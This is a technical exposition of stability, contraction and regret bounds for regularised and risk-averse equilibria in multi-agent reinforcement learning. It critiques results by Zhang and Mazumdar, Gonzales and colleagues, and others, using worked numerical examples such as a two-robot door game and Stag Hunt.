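
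Zhang and Mazumdar's Theorem 4.2 gives a condition for contraction. The lifted stage game must be strongly monotone with modulus α, the penalty D must be a metric with Lipschitz constant L, and the discount factor must satisfy

γ ≤ α / (α + 2L(√k₁ + √k₂)),

where k₁ and k₂ are the numbers of actions. The proof has three steps.

1. Let two sets of payoff tables differ by at most δ. A player's equilibrium value then changes by at most δ, plus the change in its penalty D(p, π) when the opponent's policy π moves.
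2. The change in the penalty is at most L times the movement of π. By the stage bound for the lifted game, π moves by at most 2(√k₁ + √k₂)δ/α in ℓ2.
3. The adversary who chooses the next state adds no further error, and discounting multiplies everything by γ. T therefore changes distances by a factor of at most γ(1 + 2L(√k₁ + √k₂)/α).

This factor, like 1 + CM/2, is the sum of a direct effect and an effect through the opponent. Here the opponent's actual policy enters only through the penalty, so L replaces the payoffs. When γ equals the stated limit, the factor is 1, so a contraction requires γ to be strictly smaller.

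### How restrictive the discount condition is

As stated, Theorem 4.2 covers no penalty, because it assumes that D is a metric. Strong monotonicity requires D to be strongly convex in p, and the midpoint argument showed that no metric is. Assuming instead that D is L-Lipschitz in its second argument fixes this, because the proof uses the triangle inequality only in its first two steps, to bound how much D(p, π) changes with π. The squared distance D(p, q) = (c/2)‖p − q‖₂² is not a metric, but it meets this condition with L = √2 c.

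The repaired theorem still applies only to very impatient players. Suppose D is never negative and is zero when p = q, as expected of a penalty for departing from q. We derive the following limit here.

1. Strong monotonicity requires D to have a modulus of at least α in p. Since D(p, q) is smallest at p = q, where it is zero, D(p, q) ≥ (α/2)‖p − q‖₂².
2. Let p and q be two different pure strategies. They are √2 apart in ℓ2, so D(p, q) ≥ α.
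3. Moving the second argument from p to q therefore raises the penalty from 0 to at least α over a distance of √2. Hence L ≥ α/√2.
4. Putting this into the condition on γ gives

γ ≤ 1 / (1 + √2(√k₁ + √k₂)).

The discount factor γ cannot exceed 0.2 when each player has two actions, or about 0.1 when each has ten. At γ = 0.2, a reward two steps away counts for 4% of its size. The tighter stage constant from the discussion of the lifted game, √(2k₁ + 2k₂)/α, raises the limit to 1/(1 + √(k₁ + k₂)), which is one third when each player has two actions.

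A larger λ or a different τ cannot raise this limit. The modulus α is at most the curvature of D, and increasing that curvature also increases L.

The limit comes from the method of proof, however, and not from the games. If λ is large enough, the policies hardly respond to the Q-values, so T should be a contraction for any γ < 1. For two risk-neutral players who use softmax, this can be made precise with the bound δ/(λ − M/2) on each player's policy change, where M is the range of the Q-values. The stage value then changes by at most λ/(λ − M/2) times the error. If rewards lie between 0 and 1 and every state offers a player the same number of actions, M is at most 1/(1 − γ), and T is a contraction whenever

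λ > 1 / (2(1 − γ)²).

So the condition can be met at any discount factor, even without risk aversion, but at γ = 0.9 it requires λ > 50, while the Q-values differ by at most 10. With two actions, a player would then choose the better one at most 55% of the time. (This calculation is also the report's own.) The risk penalty removes the need to know the range of the payoffs, but the known proof then restricts γ.

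### Learning while the stage games change

Applying T exactly means solving a stage game in every state at every iteration. In their 2026 paper, Zhang and Mazumdar replace this with an actor–critic method, which updates policies (the actor) and Q-values (the critic) side by side. Each iteration has two parts:

- every player and every imagined adversary takes one gradient step in the current stage games;
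- the Q-values move a small fraction of the way towards the values that the new strategies imply.

The policy steps must be much larger than the Q-value steps. Most actor–critic methods do the opposite, because for a single agent each policy step improves performance once the critic is accurate. That argument fails in a general-sum game, where one player's improvement can harm another. Here the strong monotonicity of the lifted game moves the strategies quickly towards the equilibrium of the current Q-values. The Q-values then change almost as if T had been applied, and they converge because T is a contraction. With many policy steps for each Q-value step, the method would become a risk-averse form of Nash Q-learning.

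With known transition probabilities and constant step sizes, the policies approach the RQE geometrically. After t iterations, their distance from it is at most a constant times (1 − (1 − γ₀)a/2)ᵗ, where a is the step size for the Q-values. For γ₀ = 0.9 and a = 0.01, this bound halves about every 1,400 iterations.

When the agents learn from sampled transitions, the expected squared distance falls only to a level proportional to the step size a, unless the steps shrink over time. The guaranteed rate of convergence is also multiplied by the frequency of the rarest combination of state and joint action. Two agents with five moves each on a grid of 25 cells have 15,625 such combinations, so the guaranteed rate falls by a factor of at least 15,625. Halving the transient part of the bound would take more than 20 million updates. The theorem proves convergence, but the guaranteed rate is too slow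 to explain success in practice.

(The paper calls the method single-timescale, because the ratio of the two step sizes stays fixed. The conference listing, *Provably Convergent Actor-Critic in Risk-averse MARL*, calls it two-timescale.)

The theorem requires the lifted game to be strongly monotone, the penalties and regularisers to be smooth, and T to be a contraction. With sampling, every policy must also lead the agents through all states, and every action must keep some minimum probability. KL and the log barrier are not smooth near the edge of the strategy set, so Zhang and Mazumdar suggest restricting the policies to those whose probabilities all exceed a fixed minimum.

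The contraction result again assumes either a metric or, as a new alternative, KL with the log barrier and bounded Q-values, with γ below some threshold. KL(p‖q) grows without limit as an entry of q approaches zero, but the log barrier and bounded Q-values together keep equilibrium probabilities away from zero. If payoffs span a range of M, no equilibrium probability is below 1/(k + M/λ), and on such policies KL(p‖q)/τ has a Lipschitz constant of at most (k + M/λ)/τ in q. The modulus α is at most 1/τ. Substituting these bounds into the 2025 formula gives, by this report's calculation, a threshold below 0.09 when each player has two actions. A finer argument might raise the threshold, but KL with the log barrier does not by itself guarantee contraction over long horizons.

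### What the experiments add

Zhang and Mazumdar tested the approach in three settings. The first is a one-shot inspection game, in which one player decides whether to break a rule and the other whether to check. Without regularisation, gradient descent failed to converge. With KL, the log barrier and λ = 0.2, it converged faster as τ increased. This result supports the theory of the stage game, but the game involves no discounting.

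The second is the gridworld mentioned earlier, with 25 cells and episodes of 50 steps. When both agents reach the cooperation zone, they earn 2 each per step. If only one defects, it earns 3 and the cooperator earns 0.5. If both defect, they earn nothing. Risk-neutral agents therefore have two equilibria, since either agent can be the one that defects while the other cooperates. Zhang and Mazumdar attribute the inconsistent training runs to this. Risk-averse agents settled on cooperation because they expect to gain little from defecting when their imagined adversaries defect as well. Two standard algorithms, MAPPO and MADDPG, were also unstable over five runs each.

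The discount factor in this experiment was 0.99, far above the limits derived here for the 2025 theorem. The result shows that risk aversion can remove a harmful choice between equilibria, but the contraction theorem doesn't explain it.

In the third setting, two agents learn to chase a runner whose policy is fixed. The final rewards over five runs were as follows.

| Method | Mean reward | Standard deviation |
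|---|---|---|
| Risk-averse actor–critic | 36.74 | 2.65 |
| MAPPO | 35.50 | 4.91 |
| MADDPG | 30.20 | 9.53 |

The mean is higher than MAPPO's by less than half of either standard deviation. The spread between runs is more relevant, and it is 1.9 times as large for MAPPO and 3.6 times as large for MADDPG. With five runs each, the ratio must be about 3.1 to be significant in a standard F-test at the 5% level, so the difference from MAPPO could be chance. Comparing the method with its own risk-neutral version isolates the effect of risk aversion better, because the rest of the algorithm stays the same. Zhang and Mazumdar report that the risk-neutral version had similar final performance but less consistent training curves.

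### A population in place of opponents

In a mean-field game, no individual can influence the population, but the population as a whole still responds to errors. The distribution m of the population over states affects rewards and transitions, which determine an individual's best policy. Once everyone follows that policy, m changes. An equilibrium is a distribution that results when everyone follows the best policy for that distribution.

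A simple way to look for an equilibrium is to compute the best policy for the current population distribution m, let the population follow it for one step, and repeat. This requires the policy to change gradually with m, which Anahtarci and colleagues find much harder to prove than the same property of the optimal value. They criticise an earlier Q-learning method for assuming that its operators are contractions, because proving this is a substantial part of the problem.

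We can compute the necessary curvature in their regularised model. They assume that changing m by x in ℓ1 changes any reward by at most L₁x, and the distribution of the next state by at most K₁x in ℓ1. Moving an individual to a different state changes the reward by at most L₁ and the next-state distribution by at most K₁, and changing the action changes each by at most twice as much. The regulariser has modulus ρ in ℓ1. These assumptions give the constants for the iteration just described, as follows.

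1. The values of any two states differ by at most S = L₁/(1 − γK₁/2).
2. If m changes by x, the optimal Q-values change by at most Sx/(1 − γ).
3. By the one-agent bound, the policy then changes by at most Sx/((1 − γ)ρ) in ℓ1. The policy's Lipschitz constant in m is therefore S/((1 − γ)ρ).
4. The next population distribution changes by at most x times

K₁ [3/2 + (S/ρ)(1/2 + 1/(1 − γ))].

The iteration is a contraction if this factor is below 1, which requires K₁ < 2/3 and

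ρ > K₁S (1/2 + 1/(1 − γ)) / (1 − 3K₁/2).

The term 3K₁/2 measures how strongly the current population directly affects the next one. It would remain even if the policy never changed, so no regulariser can reduce it. The other term comes from the policy's response, which weakens as ρ rises.

With L₁ = 1, K₁ = 0.2 and entropy as the regulariser (so that ρ = λ), the condition at γ = 0.5 is λ > 0.75. The Q-values of two actions differ by at most 2.1, so an agent with two actions may still choose the better one up to 94% of the time. At γ = 0.9, the condition becomes λ > 3.3, and the agent can choose the better action at most 66% of the time.

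## The price of stability in regret

Raising λ satisfies most of the stability conditions described so far, but it also makes agents take poor actions more often. Regret measures the resulting loss by adding up, over all episodes, how far an agent falls short of a benchmark.

The regret caused by regularisation depends on whether it is measured in the original game or the regularised one. Suppose a robot choosing between two doors values them at 0.6 and 0.4 and uses softmax with λ = 0.1. It takes the better door 88% of the time, so its average regret in the original problem is 0.024 per choice. Its regret in the regularised problem is zero, because the payoff there also includes λ times the entropy of the robot's strategy, and softmax maximises that total.

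### What entropy costs

Playing the best action with certainty has zero entropy. Its payoff therefore cannot exceed the softmax policy's payoff plus λ times that policy's entropy, or softmax would not be optimal in the regularised problem. With |A| actions, entropy is at most log|A|. In a QRE, then, no player can gain more than

λ log|A|

in the original game by changing its own strategy.

The loss never reaches this bound. Entropy equals log|A| only for the uniform policy, and softmax is uniform only when all actions are equally good, in which case the loss is zero. The largest possible loss is xλ, where x solves xeˣ = (|A| − 1)/e. For four actions this is 0.60λ, compared with 1.39λ from the general bound, and for ten actions it is 1.10λ, compared with 2.30λ.

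Neither figure includes what players lose by failing to coordinate. In the door game with α = 1 and λ ≥ ½, each robot goes left half the time. Neither could gain by deviating alone, so their exploitability is zero. Yet they earn ½ on average when they could earn 1.

### Choosing λ when policies must be close

Some guarantees depend on the distance between the learned policy and the true equilibrium policy, such as Gonzales and colleagues' bound on how policy errors change values over several steps. (Exploitability can be small without such closeness.) If the policy error is proportional to δ/λ and the resulting loss is proportional to the policy error, the total loss in the original game is at most

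λ log|A| + Cδ/λ,

where C depends on the range of the payoffs and on how many players' policies move. Setting the derivative with respect to λ to zero gives

λ = √(Cδ/log|A|),

and the total is then 2√(Cδ log|A|). With four actions, C = 1 and δ = 0.01, the best λ is about 0.085 and the total is about 0.24.

For a single player or a two-player zero-sum game, any positive λ gives a unique equilibrium, so this calculation is valid. For two-player games in general, with payoffs between 0 and 1, uniqueness is guaranteed only when λ > ½. At λ = 0.085 the door game has three equilibria, and no finite C bounds the jump between them.

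Using the bound δ/(λ − ½) for policy changes moves the best λ to 0.585 and the total regret bound to 0.93, which guarantees almost nothing when payoffs cannot exceed 1. The sharper bias bound for four actions, 0.60λ, lowers the total to 0.46, at λ = 0.63. Most of that total therefore comes from raising λ to the uniqueness threshold, and more data cannot reduce that part.

Even without a threshold, the total loss falls slowly as the estimation error δ shrinks, because it is proportional to √δ. If δ shrinks as 1/√n with n samples, the loss shrinks as n^(−1/4), so reducing it by a factor of ten takes 10,000 times as much data.

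### Why the regularised loss is quadratic

A lone player loses much less from the same error when the loss is measured in the regularised objective. Let q be the true action values and q̂ the estimates, with no entry wrong by more than δ. Let π̂ be the best regularised policy for q̂. As before, Ω\* is the convex conjugate, the best regularised payoff as a function of the values.

1. The player could obtain Ω\*(q). With π̂ it obtains ⟨q, π̂⟩ − λh(π̂).
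2. Since π̂ is optimal for q̂, −λh(π̂) = Ω\*(q̂) − ⟨q̂, π̂⟩.
3. The loss is therefore Ω\*(q) − Ω\*(q̂) − ⟨q − q̂, π̂⟩.
4. The policy π̂ is the slope of Ω\* at q̂. The loss is thus the height of the graph of Ω\* above its tangent plane at q̂, measured at q.
5. With entropy, the slope changes by at most 1/λ per unit of error. Moving a distance t away from q̂ changes it by at most t/λ, and adding this up from 0 to δ gives a height of at most

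δ²/(2λ).

The regularised payoff is almost flat near its maximum, so a small error in the policy reduces it very little. With δ = 0.01 and λ = 0.085, the loss is at most 0.0006, whereas the term Cδ/λ is 0.12.

The quadratic bound also improves the guarantee in the original problem. With the entropy bias included, the loss is at most λ log|A| + δ²/(2λ), which is smallest at λ = δ/√(2 log|A|). With four actions and δ = 0.01, the best λ is 0.006 and the total is 0.017. But a player with no regulariser already loses at most 2δ = 0.02. This agrees with Geist and colleagues' finding that regularisation neither improves nor worsens an algorithm's loss bound.

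### Logarithmic regret

As a learner's estimates improve with data, regret grows more slowly if the loss per round is quadratic in the estimation error than if it is linear. Suppose the error δ after t rounds is 1/√t. A loss of 2δ per round adds up to about 400 over 10,000 rounds and about 4,000 over a million, because the sum grows as √T. With λ = 0.1, the quadratic bound adds up to about 49 and 72, because the sum of 1/t grows only as log T.

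Zhao, Ye and colleagues (2025), in *Logarithmic Regret for Online KL-Regularized Reinforcement Learning*, prove a bound of this kind for contextual bandits, in which a learner sees a context, chooses one action and receives a reward. The regulariser is the KL divergence from a fixed reference policy. In each round, the algorithm

- fits a reward function to all past data by least squares;
- adds a bonus that is larger where the data say less, so that the estimate is very likely too high everywhere;
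- plays the reference policy reweighted by exp(estimate/λ).

The regret in a round is at most 1/λ times the average squared error of the raised estimate. The bonus ensures that this average is over the actions the learner plays. The algorithm gathers data on the same actions whose errors cause the regret, so the sum of the squared errors grows only logarithmically. Total regret over T rounds is of order (1/λ) D log(NT), where N is the number of candidate reward functions and D measures how often new data can still reveal errors in the learner's estimate.

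Earlier analyses used the fact that the chosen policy maximises its estimated objective, but only to discard a negative term. This left a sum of unsquared bonuses, which grows as √T. A previous fast-rate result kept the curvature but required data that covered the actions well from the start.

For decisions over H steps, Zhao and colleagues replace the optimal policy with the learned policy one step at a time, so that each replacement adds a one-step quadratic loss. The regret remains logarithmic in T but has an extra dependence on H.

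The regret in this result includes the KL penalty, which weakens the proposed connection to the small number of samples that language models need in fine-tuning. Measuring regret in reward alone adds a bias of up to λ log|A| per round when the reference policy is uniform. The bound becomes λT log|A| + (1/λ) D log(NT), and the best λ brings it back to order √T, up to logarithms. The fast rate therefore applies when staying near the reference policy is itself a goal.

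### Zero-sum and preference games

The quadratic bound extends directly to games. At an equilibrium of the estimated regularised game, each player's policy is optimal for its estimated action values when the opponents' policies are held fixed. Since these estimates are within δ of the true values, each player can gain at most δ²/(2λ) in the true regularised game by deviating. In a two-player zero-sum game, the sum of the players' largest possible gains is the duality gap, the usual measure of distance from equilibrium, and it is at most δ²/λ.

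Chen, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Offline Two-Player Zero-Sum Markov Games with KL Regularization*, study zero-sum games over several steps, when the learner has only a fixed set of n recorded games. Their first algorithm works backwards from the last step, and at each step it fits Q̂ by least squares, solves the regularised stage game exactly and passes its value to the step before. The duality gap shrinks as 1/n, up to logarithmic factors, whereas earlier methods for such games achieved 1/√n.

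The recorded games must cover what would happen if either player alone deviated from equilibrium. Earlier methods had to construct and tune a separate penalty for poorly known actions, but Chen and colleagues do not need one. An action that the reference policy almost never takes stays rare in the learned policy, whatever its estimated value. This protects against wild overestimates, but it also keeps the learned policy from favouring a good action that the reference policy rarely takes.

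The second algorithm replaces the exact solution of each stage game with T rounds of self-play, which adds an error of order 1/√T. For this error to be as small as 1/n, where n is the number of recorded games, T must be of order n². With 10,000 recorded games, that means about 100 million rounds per stage.

The abstract describes the goal as learning Nash equilibria, but the duality gap includes both players' KL penalties. A pair of policies with zero gap is therefore an equilibrium of the regularised game, but it can still be exploitable in the original game.

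The same mathematics applies to preference games for language models. Two copies of a model each write a response to a prompt, and a preference model estimates the probability that a judge prefers one response to the other. This estimate replaces Q̂, and a KL penalty keeps each player close to the original model. The two winning probabilities sum to 1, so the regularised game has a unique equilibrium for every λ > 0.

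According to Zhao and colleagues, earlier analyses of these games discarded the KL term and so obtained the same rates as without regularisation. Chen and colleagues list the rate for one of these analyses, by Ye and co-authors in 2024, as 1/√n. The quadratic bound shows how much is lost by discarding the term. If no estimated preference is wrong by more than 0.05 and λ = 0.1, the policies may move by as much as 0.7 (both players' ℓ1 changes combined), but neither player can gain more than 0.0125 in the regularised game.

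The bias is more serious here. There are far too many possible responses for λ log|A| to be useful, and the reference policy is not uniform. Shifting all probability onto a set of responses that the original model produces with probability p incurs a penalty of λ log(1/p). With λ = 0.1, the penalty is 0.46 if the original model writes such responses once in 100 attempts, and 1.4 if it does so once in a million. Since payoffs cannot exceed 1, a player would not make the second shift even if those responses always won.

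### The regret theorem for risk-averse equilibria

The algorithm of Gonzales and colleagues, RQRE-OVI, learns during play, in general-sum games with risk-averse players. Rewards and transitions are linear in d known features. In each episode it works backwards through the H steps, estimates Q by regression, adds an exploration bonus and computes an RQE of every stage game it needs. After K episodes, with high probability, the regret is at most of order

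L B √(Kd³H³) + KH(ε_env + L(ε_pol + ε_eq)),

up to logarithms. L is the Lipschitz constant of the environment's risk measure, which is at most 1 for convex risk measures. B is an upper bound on the values. The last three quantities are errors in estimating the environment risk, in evaluating the risk from other players and in solving the stage games.

The first term comes from adding up the exploration bonuses.

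1. The bonus for a feature vector φ is β√(φᵀΛ⁻¹φ). The matrix Λ collects past feature vectors, so the bonus shrinks in directions that the agents have often visited.
2. The factor β is of order B√(d²H). It has to hold for every value function that the equilibrium step might produce, which makes it larger than for one agent.
3. The squares of the roots in line 1 add up to order Hd. Over KH steps, the roots themselves then add up to at most order H√(Kd), by the Cauchy–Schwarz inequality.
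4. Multiplying gives B√(d²H) × H√(Kd) = B√(Kd³H³).

Regret is at most KB, so the bound is informative only when K exceeds about d³H³, ignoring constants and logarithms. With d = 10 features and H = 10 steps, that is a million episodes. The proof sums the bonuses without squaring them, as older bandit analyses did, so it does not use the quadratic loss.

Line 2 contains a gap that stability can close. The proof compares the values from two nearby tables under a fixed policy, but the algorithm computes a new policy from each table. If the equilibrium jumps, nearby tables can produce very different values, and a finite set of representative tables no longer approximates all of them. If the policy has a finite Lipschitz constant, a finer set suffices, and β depends on its size only logarithmically. The argument therefore needs a finite stability constant, but even a large one adds little to the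 regret.

### What the regret is measured against

Regret in each episode is the most that any player could gain by switching to a best reply to the other players' current policies. This gain is measured with risk adjustments and regularisers included, so zero regret means that the players are at an RQE. Even then, a risk-neutral player may still be able to gain up to Hλ log|A| per episode in the original game.

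Other papers define "regret" differently. In *Bayesian Learning in Episodic Zero-Sum Games* (2026), it is the equilibrium policies' total reward minus the total reward of the policies played. One player's regret is then the negative of the other's, and mistakes can cancel across episodes. Suppose two robots each choose a door, and the first wins 1 from the second if the doors match and loses 1 if they don't. If their choices are pure and alternate between matching and mismatching, this regret stays near zero, even though the losing robot in each episode could have gained 2 by switching doors. Gonzales and colleagues' measure would include every such gain.

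Including the entropy bonus also affects the size of the bound. Over H steps a player can collect up to H in rewards and Hλ log|A| in entropy bonuses, so Gonzales and colleagues set

B = H(1 + log|A|/ε) = H(1 + λ log|A|).

With ten steps and four actions, B rises from 10 without regularisation to 11.2 at λ = 0.085 and 79 at λ = 5, which is the contraction threshold when Q-values reach 10. They call this increase the price of uniqueness and Lipschitz stability.

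The factor 1 + λ log|A|, which accounts for part of this added regret, reflects the zero point of the value scale more than any difficulty in learning. Subtracting the constant λ log|A| from the entropy bonus at every step turns the bonus into a KL penalty for departing from the uniform policy. This leaves the policies unchanged, because the constant affects all of them equally. A best-responding player's regularised value then lies between its average payoff under uniform play and its best payoff. Zhao and colleagues use the KL form, and their optimal values stay between 0 and 1 whenever the Q-values do. With the same change, the values that the regression has to fit in Gonzales and colleagues' algorithm would stay between 0 and H for every λ, if the stage equilibria are exact.

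In either form, increasing λ does not improve the leading term, and it increases the bias in the original game. Regularising can therefore be justified only by greater stability or by making the equilibria easier to compute.

### Solver error and risk estimation

The remaining terms grow in proportion to K, so a fixed inaccuracy adds the same regret in every episode. The solver's error must shrink as 1/√K for its contribution to regret to grow no faster than √K.

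However, the theorem's condition on the solver is too weak. It requires only that each player's value at the computed policies be within ε_eq of its value at the exact equilibrium. Suppose that in the door game the first robot earns 1 for a match, the second earns 1 for a mismatch, and λ = 0.01. At the exact equilibrium, each robot chooses left or right with equal probability and earns ½ on average. If the solver instead makes the second robot always go left, both still earn ½ on average, and the only change in value is the second robot's lost entropy bonus of 0.007. But the first robot could now gain 0.49 by always going left as well. Regret therefore grows by 0.49 per episode, while the theorem's long-run bound is only 0.007 per episode.

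We can repair this step by requiring that no player can gain more than ε_eq by deviating in the stage game. This requirement also makes the solver's task easier to state. Gonzales and colleagues' corollary bounds ε_eq by a multiple of B√(Δ/τ), where Δ is the solver's duality gap, and they conclude that greater risk aversion relaxes the accuracy requirement. If Δ already bounds the gain from deviating, it can replace ε_eq directly, without the square root or τ.

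The difference is large for solvers whose gap shrinks slowly. With B = 10, τ = 1 and 1,000 episodes, and ignoring constants and logarithms, a general no-regret method needs about 10 billion iterations per stage game to bring ε_eq down to 1/√K under the corollary's formula. The direct route, used in an appendix to the same paper, needs about 100,000. If the stage game is strongly monotone, this curvature makes the error fall geometrically, so the number of iterations grows only with log K.

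Estimating entropic risk can cost far more than either. From m sampled next states, Gonzales and colleagues bound the error by a multiple of

(exp(τB)/τ) √(log(nH/δ′)/m),

where n is the number of players and δ′ the permitted probability of failure. The exponential arises because rare bad outcomes dominate the risk of a very cautious player. The earlier gamble that pays 10, but nothing with probability 0.001, is worth 6.86 at τ = 1. After 1,000 samples there is still a 37% chance that the bad outcome has never occurred, and the estimate is then 10.

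For values Z between 0 and B, the quantity exp(τZ) lies between 1 and exp(τB), and the sampling error depends on the width of this interval. A standard concentration inequality then gives the factor (exp(τB) − 1)/τ, which approaches B as τ goes to zero. The larger factor exp(τB)/τ is smallest at τ = 1/B, but this does not mean that a little risk aversion makes estimation easier than none.

| τ, with B = 10 | exp(τB)/τ | (exp(τB) − 1)/τ |
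|---|---|---|
| 0.01 | 111 | 10.5 |
| 0.1 | 27 | 17 |
| 1 | 22,000 | 22,000 |

The number of samples needed for a given accuracy grows with the square of the factor. Under the corrected bound, raising τ from 0.1 to 1 multiplies it by about 1.6 million.

Regularisation affects the factor exp(τB) through B. Counting entropy as part of the value multiplies this factor by |A|^(τλH). With four actions, ten steps and τ = 1, the multiplier is 4 at λ = 0.1 and about a million at λ = 1. Measuring the bonus as a KL penalty also avoids this increase for the equilibrium values that the algorithm estimates.

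### Lowering λ during learning

A learner can begin with strong regularisation, when its estimates are poor, and reduce λ as they improve. Gonzales and colleagues note that as λ goes to zero, B falls to H and their regret bound approaches that of the Nash algorithm, while the equilibrium computation becomes increasingly ill-conditioned. The bias λ log|A| also disappears, and any limit of the resulting equilibria is a Nash equilibrium. But the stability constant, which is 1/λ for a single player, grows without bound.

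Whether the policy still converges depends on whether λ or the error shrinks faster. The table is for a single player with four actions and an error of δ = 1/√t after t rounds. The policy error is the upper bound δ/λ on the ℓ1 distance from the correct regularised policy at the current λ. The total loss in the original problem is the sum of λ log|A| + δ²/(2λ) over all rounds.

| λ at round t | Policy error at 10,000 | Policy error at 100 million | Total loss after 10,000 | Total loss after 100 million |
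|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 throughout | 0.1 | 0.001 | 1,400 | 14 million |
| t to the power −¼ | 0.1 | 0.01 | 1,900 | 1.8 million |
| t to the power −½ | 1 | 1 | 370 | 38,000 |

Lowering λ as fast as the error in the estimated Q-function shrinks gives the smallest loss over T rounds, of order √T, but the bound on the policy error never improves. Lowering λ more slowly makes both the bias and the policy error vanish, so the policy is guaranteed to converge, but the loss grows as T to the power ¾. After 100 million rounds, the loss under the slower schedule is about 49 times the loss under the fastest one.

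A learner that improves its policy by small steps must also track an equilibrium that moves. *Uncoupled and Convergent Learning in Two-Player Zero-Sum Markov Games with Bandit Feedback* (2023) bounds the KL divergence between the current policies and the regularised equilibrium. In the bound, each step multiplies the divergence by 1 − ηλ, where η is the step size, and adds noise and a drift term for the equilibrium's movement. With η = 0.1, this factor alone halves the divergence in about 70 steps at λ = 0.1, but takes about 700 at λ = 0.01. Lowering λ therefore makes the learner track the equilibrium more slowly, and it also makes the equilibrium more sensitive to errors.

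In a zero-sum game, where the equilibrium stays unique, these are the only drawbacks. In the door game with α = 1, however, once λ falls below the threshold of ½, the robots drift towards whichever door their estimation errors favour. At λ = 0.1, they would stay with that door until the payoffs tilted against it by 0.61, so better estimates later may never undo the choice.

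## What a stable policy does and does not guarantee in play

A policy can jump in response to a tiny error and still be almost impossible to exploit. For example, if the corridor in the door game is really worth 1, neither robot could gain by deviating alone, even if an error has just made both switch doors. The case for stability therefore has to rest on something other than low exploitability.

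### Low exploitability without stability

Let π̂ be an exact Nash equilibrium of the estimated game Q̂, and let every entry of Q̂ be within δ of its true value. Suppose player i switches to a strategy x while the others keep to π̂.

1. In the true game, x earns at most δ more than it does in the estimated game.
2. In the estimated game, x earns no more than π̂ᵢ, because π̂ is an equilibrium there.
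3. In the true game, π̂ᵢ earns at most δ less than it does in the estimated game.

The player therefore gains at most 2δ by deviating, so π̂ is a 2δ-equilibrium of the true game. The proof does not depend on which equilibrium the players selected, or on how far that equilibrium would move if Q̂ changed. If π̂ is a QRE instead, line 2 fails by at most the entropy bias, so the bound becomes 2δ + λ log|A|. Both bounds also hold for risk-adjusted payoffs, since an error of δ in the payoffs changes a risk-adjusted value by at most δ.

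Over several steps, these errors add up linearly. Suppose the learner works backwards through H steps and makes a new error of at most ξ in each Q-value at each step. A player that deviates earns at most Hξ more than the learner's estimate of its value, and a player that keeps to the computed policy earns at most Hξ less than that estimate. Deviating therefore gains at most 2Hξ when the learner computes Nash equilibria, and at most H(2ξ + λ log|A|) when it computes entropy-regularised ones.

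The policy can change much more than the small gain from deviating suggests. In the earlier example of two robots taking turns, an error of 0.001 grew as it propagated back through the turns, yet neither robot could gain more than 0.002 by deviating in the regularised game.

### When the players hold different estimates

The 2δ argument assumes that all players take their strategies from the same equilibrium of the same table. It fails for the two robots that head for different doors because one estimates that the corridor is worth 0.99 and the other estimates 1.01. If the corridor is actually worth 1, either robot could have earned 1 by switching doors, so errors of 0.01 have produced an exploitability of 1.

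A Lipschitz map from tables to policies prevents this. If each player's table is within δ of the truth, the two tables differ by at most 2δ. With a Lipschitz constant of L, the partner's actual policy then differs by at most 2Lδ in ℓ1 from the one that a player expects. When payoffs span a range of M, a player can gain at most

2δ + λ log|A| + 2LMδ

by deviating. At λ = 0.6, for example, the robots with estimates of 0.99 and 1.01 go left with probabilities of about 0.51 and 0.49, and neither could gain more than about 0.013.

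However, these robots match only half the time, so each earns about ½ on average. Robots that choose the better-looking pure equilibrium do equally well on average if their estimates fall above or below 1 independently and with equal probability, because half of such pairs always match and the rest never do. In this game, stability makes all pairs perform alike but does not raise their average payoff. Every pair could earn about 1 by sharing one table or agreeing always to go left.

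In a two-player zero-sum game, separate estimates do little harm even when the policies are unstable. A player that computes its equilibrium strategy from its own estimates secures at least the true value of the game minus 2δ, whatever the opponent does. The same holds for the opponent, so neither can gain more than 4δ by deviating. Different estimates do harm mainly when players need to coordinate, which are also the games where making the policy map Lipschitz takes the most regularisation.

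### Repeated training and moving targets

Two training runs of the same algorithm end with different estimated Q-functions because the agents explore at random. If both estimates are accurate to within δ, a map from Q-functions to policies with Lipschitz constant L keeps the two runs' policies within 2Lδ of each other. Without a Lipschitz map, one run may produce a pair of robots that both go left, and the other a pair that both go right. Each pair would score well, but a robot from one run would fail with a partner from the other.

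Similar policies can still produce quite different sequences of actions. In the door game at λ = 1, L is 2, so with δ = 0.01 the policies from two runs differ by at most 0.04 in ℓ1. Even if the robots draw their actions using the same random numbers, the two runs may disagree on 2% of choices. At that rate, there is a 64% chance of at least one difference over 50 choices.

Stability also helps a learner that improves its policy in small steps while its Q-values are still changing. Suppose each policy step removes a fraction κ of the distance to the current equilibrium, and each update changes the Q-values by at most s. The equilibrium then moves by at most Ls per update, and the policy's distance from it settles at no more than Ls/κ. With κ = 0.1, s = 0.001 and L = 10, this bound is 0.1.

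If the equilibrium jumps, the distance can return to 2, and the learner needs about 29 steps to reduce it to 0.1. A learner whose estimates cross a tie more often than once every 29 steps or so may never catch up with the equilibrium. The large policy steps in Zhang and Mazumdar's actor–critic method make κ large relative to s.

### What the bound leaves open

A small Lipschitz constant is no evidence that a policy is good. The uniform policy has a Lipschitz constant of zero because it does not depend on Q̂, but if one of ten actions has a reward of 1 and the rest have a reward of 0, its expected reward is only 0.1.

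**Rarely visited states.** The bound requires every Q-value to be accurate, but learners usually minimise an average error over the states they visit. Suppose the estimates are exact except in a state that occurs once in 1,000 steps, where they are wrong by 0.3. The root-mean-square error over all visits is below 0.01, but in the rare state the bound for a lone robot with λ = 0.1 is δ/λ = 3, which exceeds the largest possible difference between two policies.

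Proposition 3 of Gonzales and colleagues assumes accurate weights for all features, which would cover such states, but their regret bound does not guarantee that accuracy. Agents can have low regret while knowing little about states they have no reason to visit, and the exploration bonus inflates Q̂ there by design. A partner that behaves unexpectedly may still take the agents to those states.

A stable policy does not guarantee a stable payoff when a partner departs from equilibrium. In Stag Hunt, each hunter gets 4 if both hunt stag. A hunter who hunts hare gets 2 whatever the other does, and one who hunts stag alone gets nothing. If a partner who normally hunts stag instead hunts hare 30% of the time, the expected payoff from hunting stag falls from 4 to 2.8, even if the hunter's estimates are perfect and its policy does not change.

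Risk aversion does offer some protection here, but not through the Lipschitz constant. With entropic risk, if a player expects its partner to follow q but the partner follows p, the player still earns, on average, at least its risk-adjusted value minus KL(p‖q)/τ. This follows from the definition of the risk measure, since the imagined adversary could have chosen p. Gonzales and colleagues call this kind of property distributional robustness.

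For example, suppose a hunter expects its partner to hunt stag 95% of the time, but the partner does so only 66.5% of the time, a KL divergence of 0.40. The guarantee is the risk-adjusted value minus the divergence divided by τ. At τ = 1, the risk-adjusted value of hunting stag is 2.70, so the hunter is guaranteed an average of at least 2.30, and it earns 2.66. At τ = 0.1, the value is 3.76 but the deduction is 4, so the inequality guarantees nothing. The protection also fails if the partner takes an action that the player thought impossible, because the divergence is then infinite.

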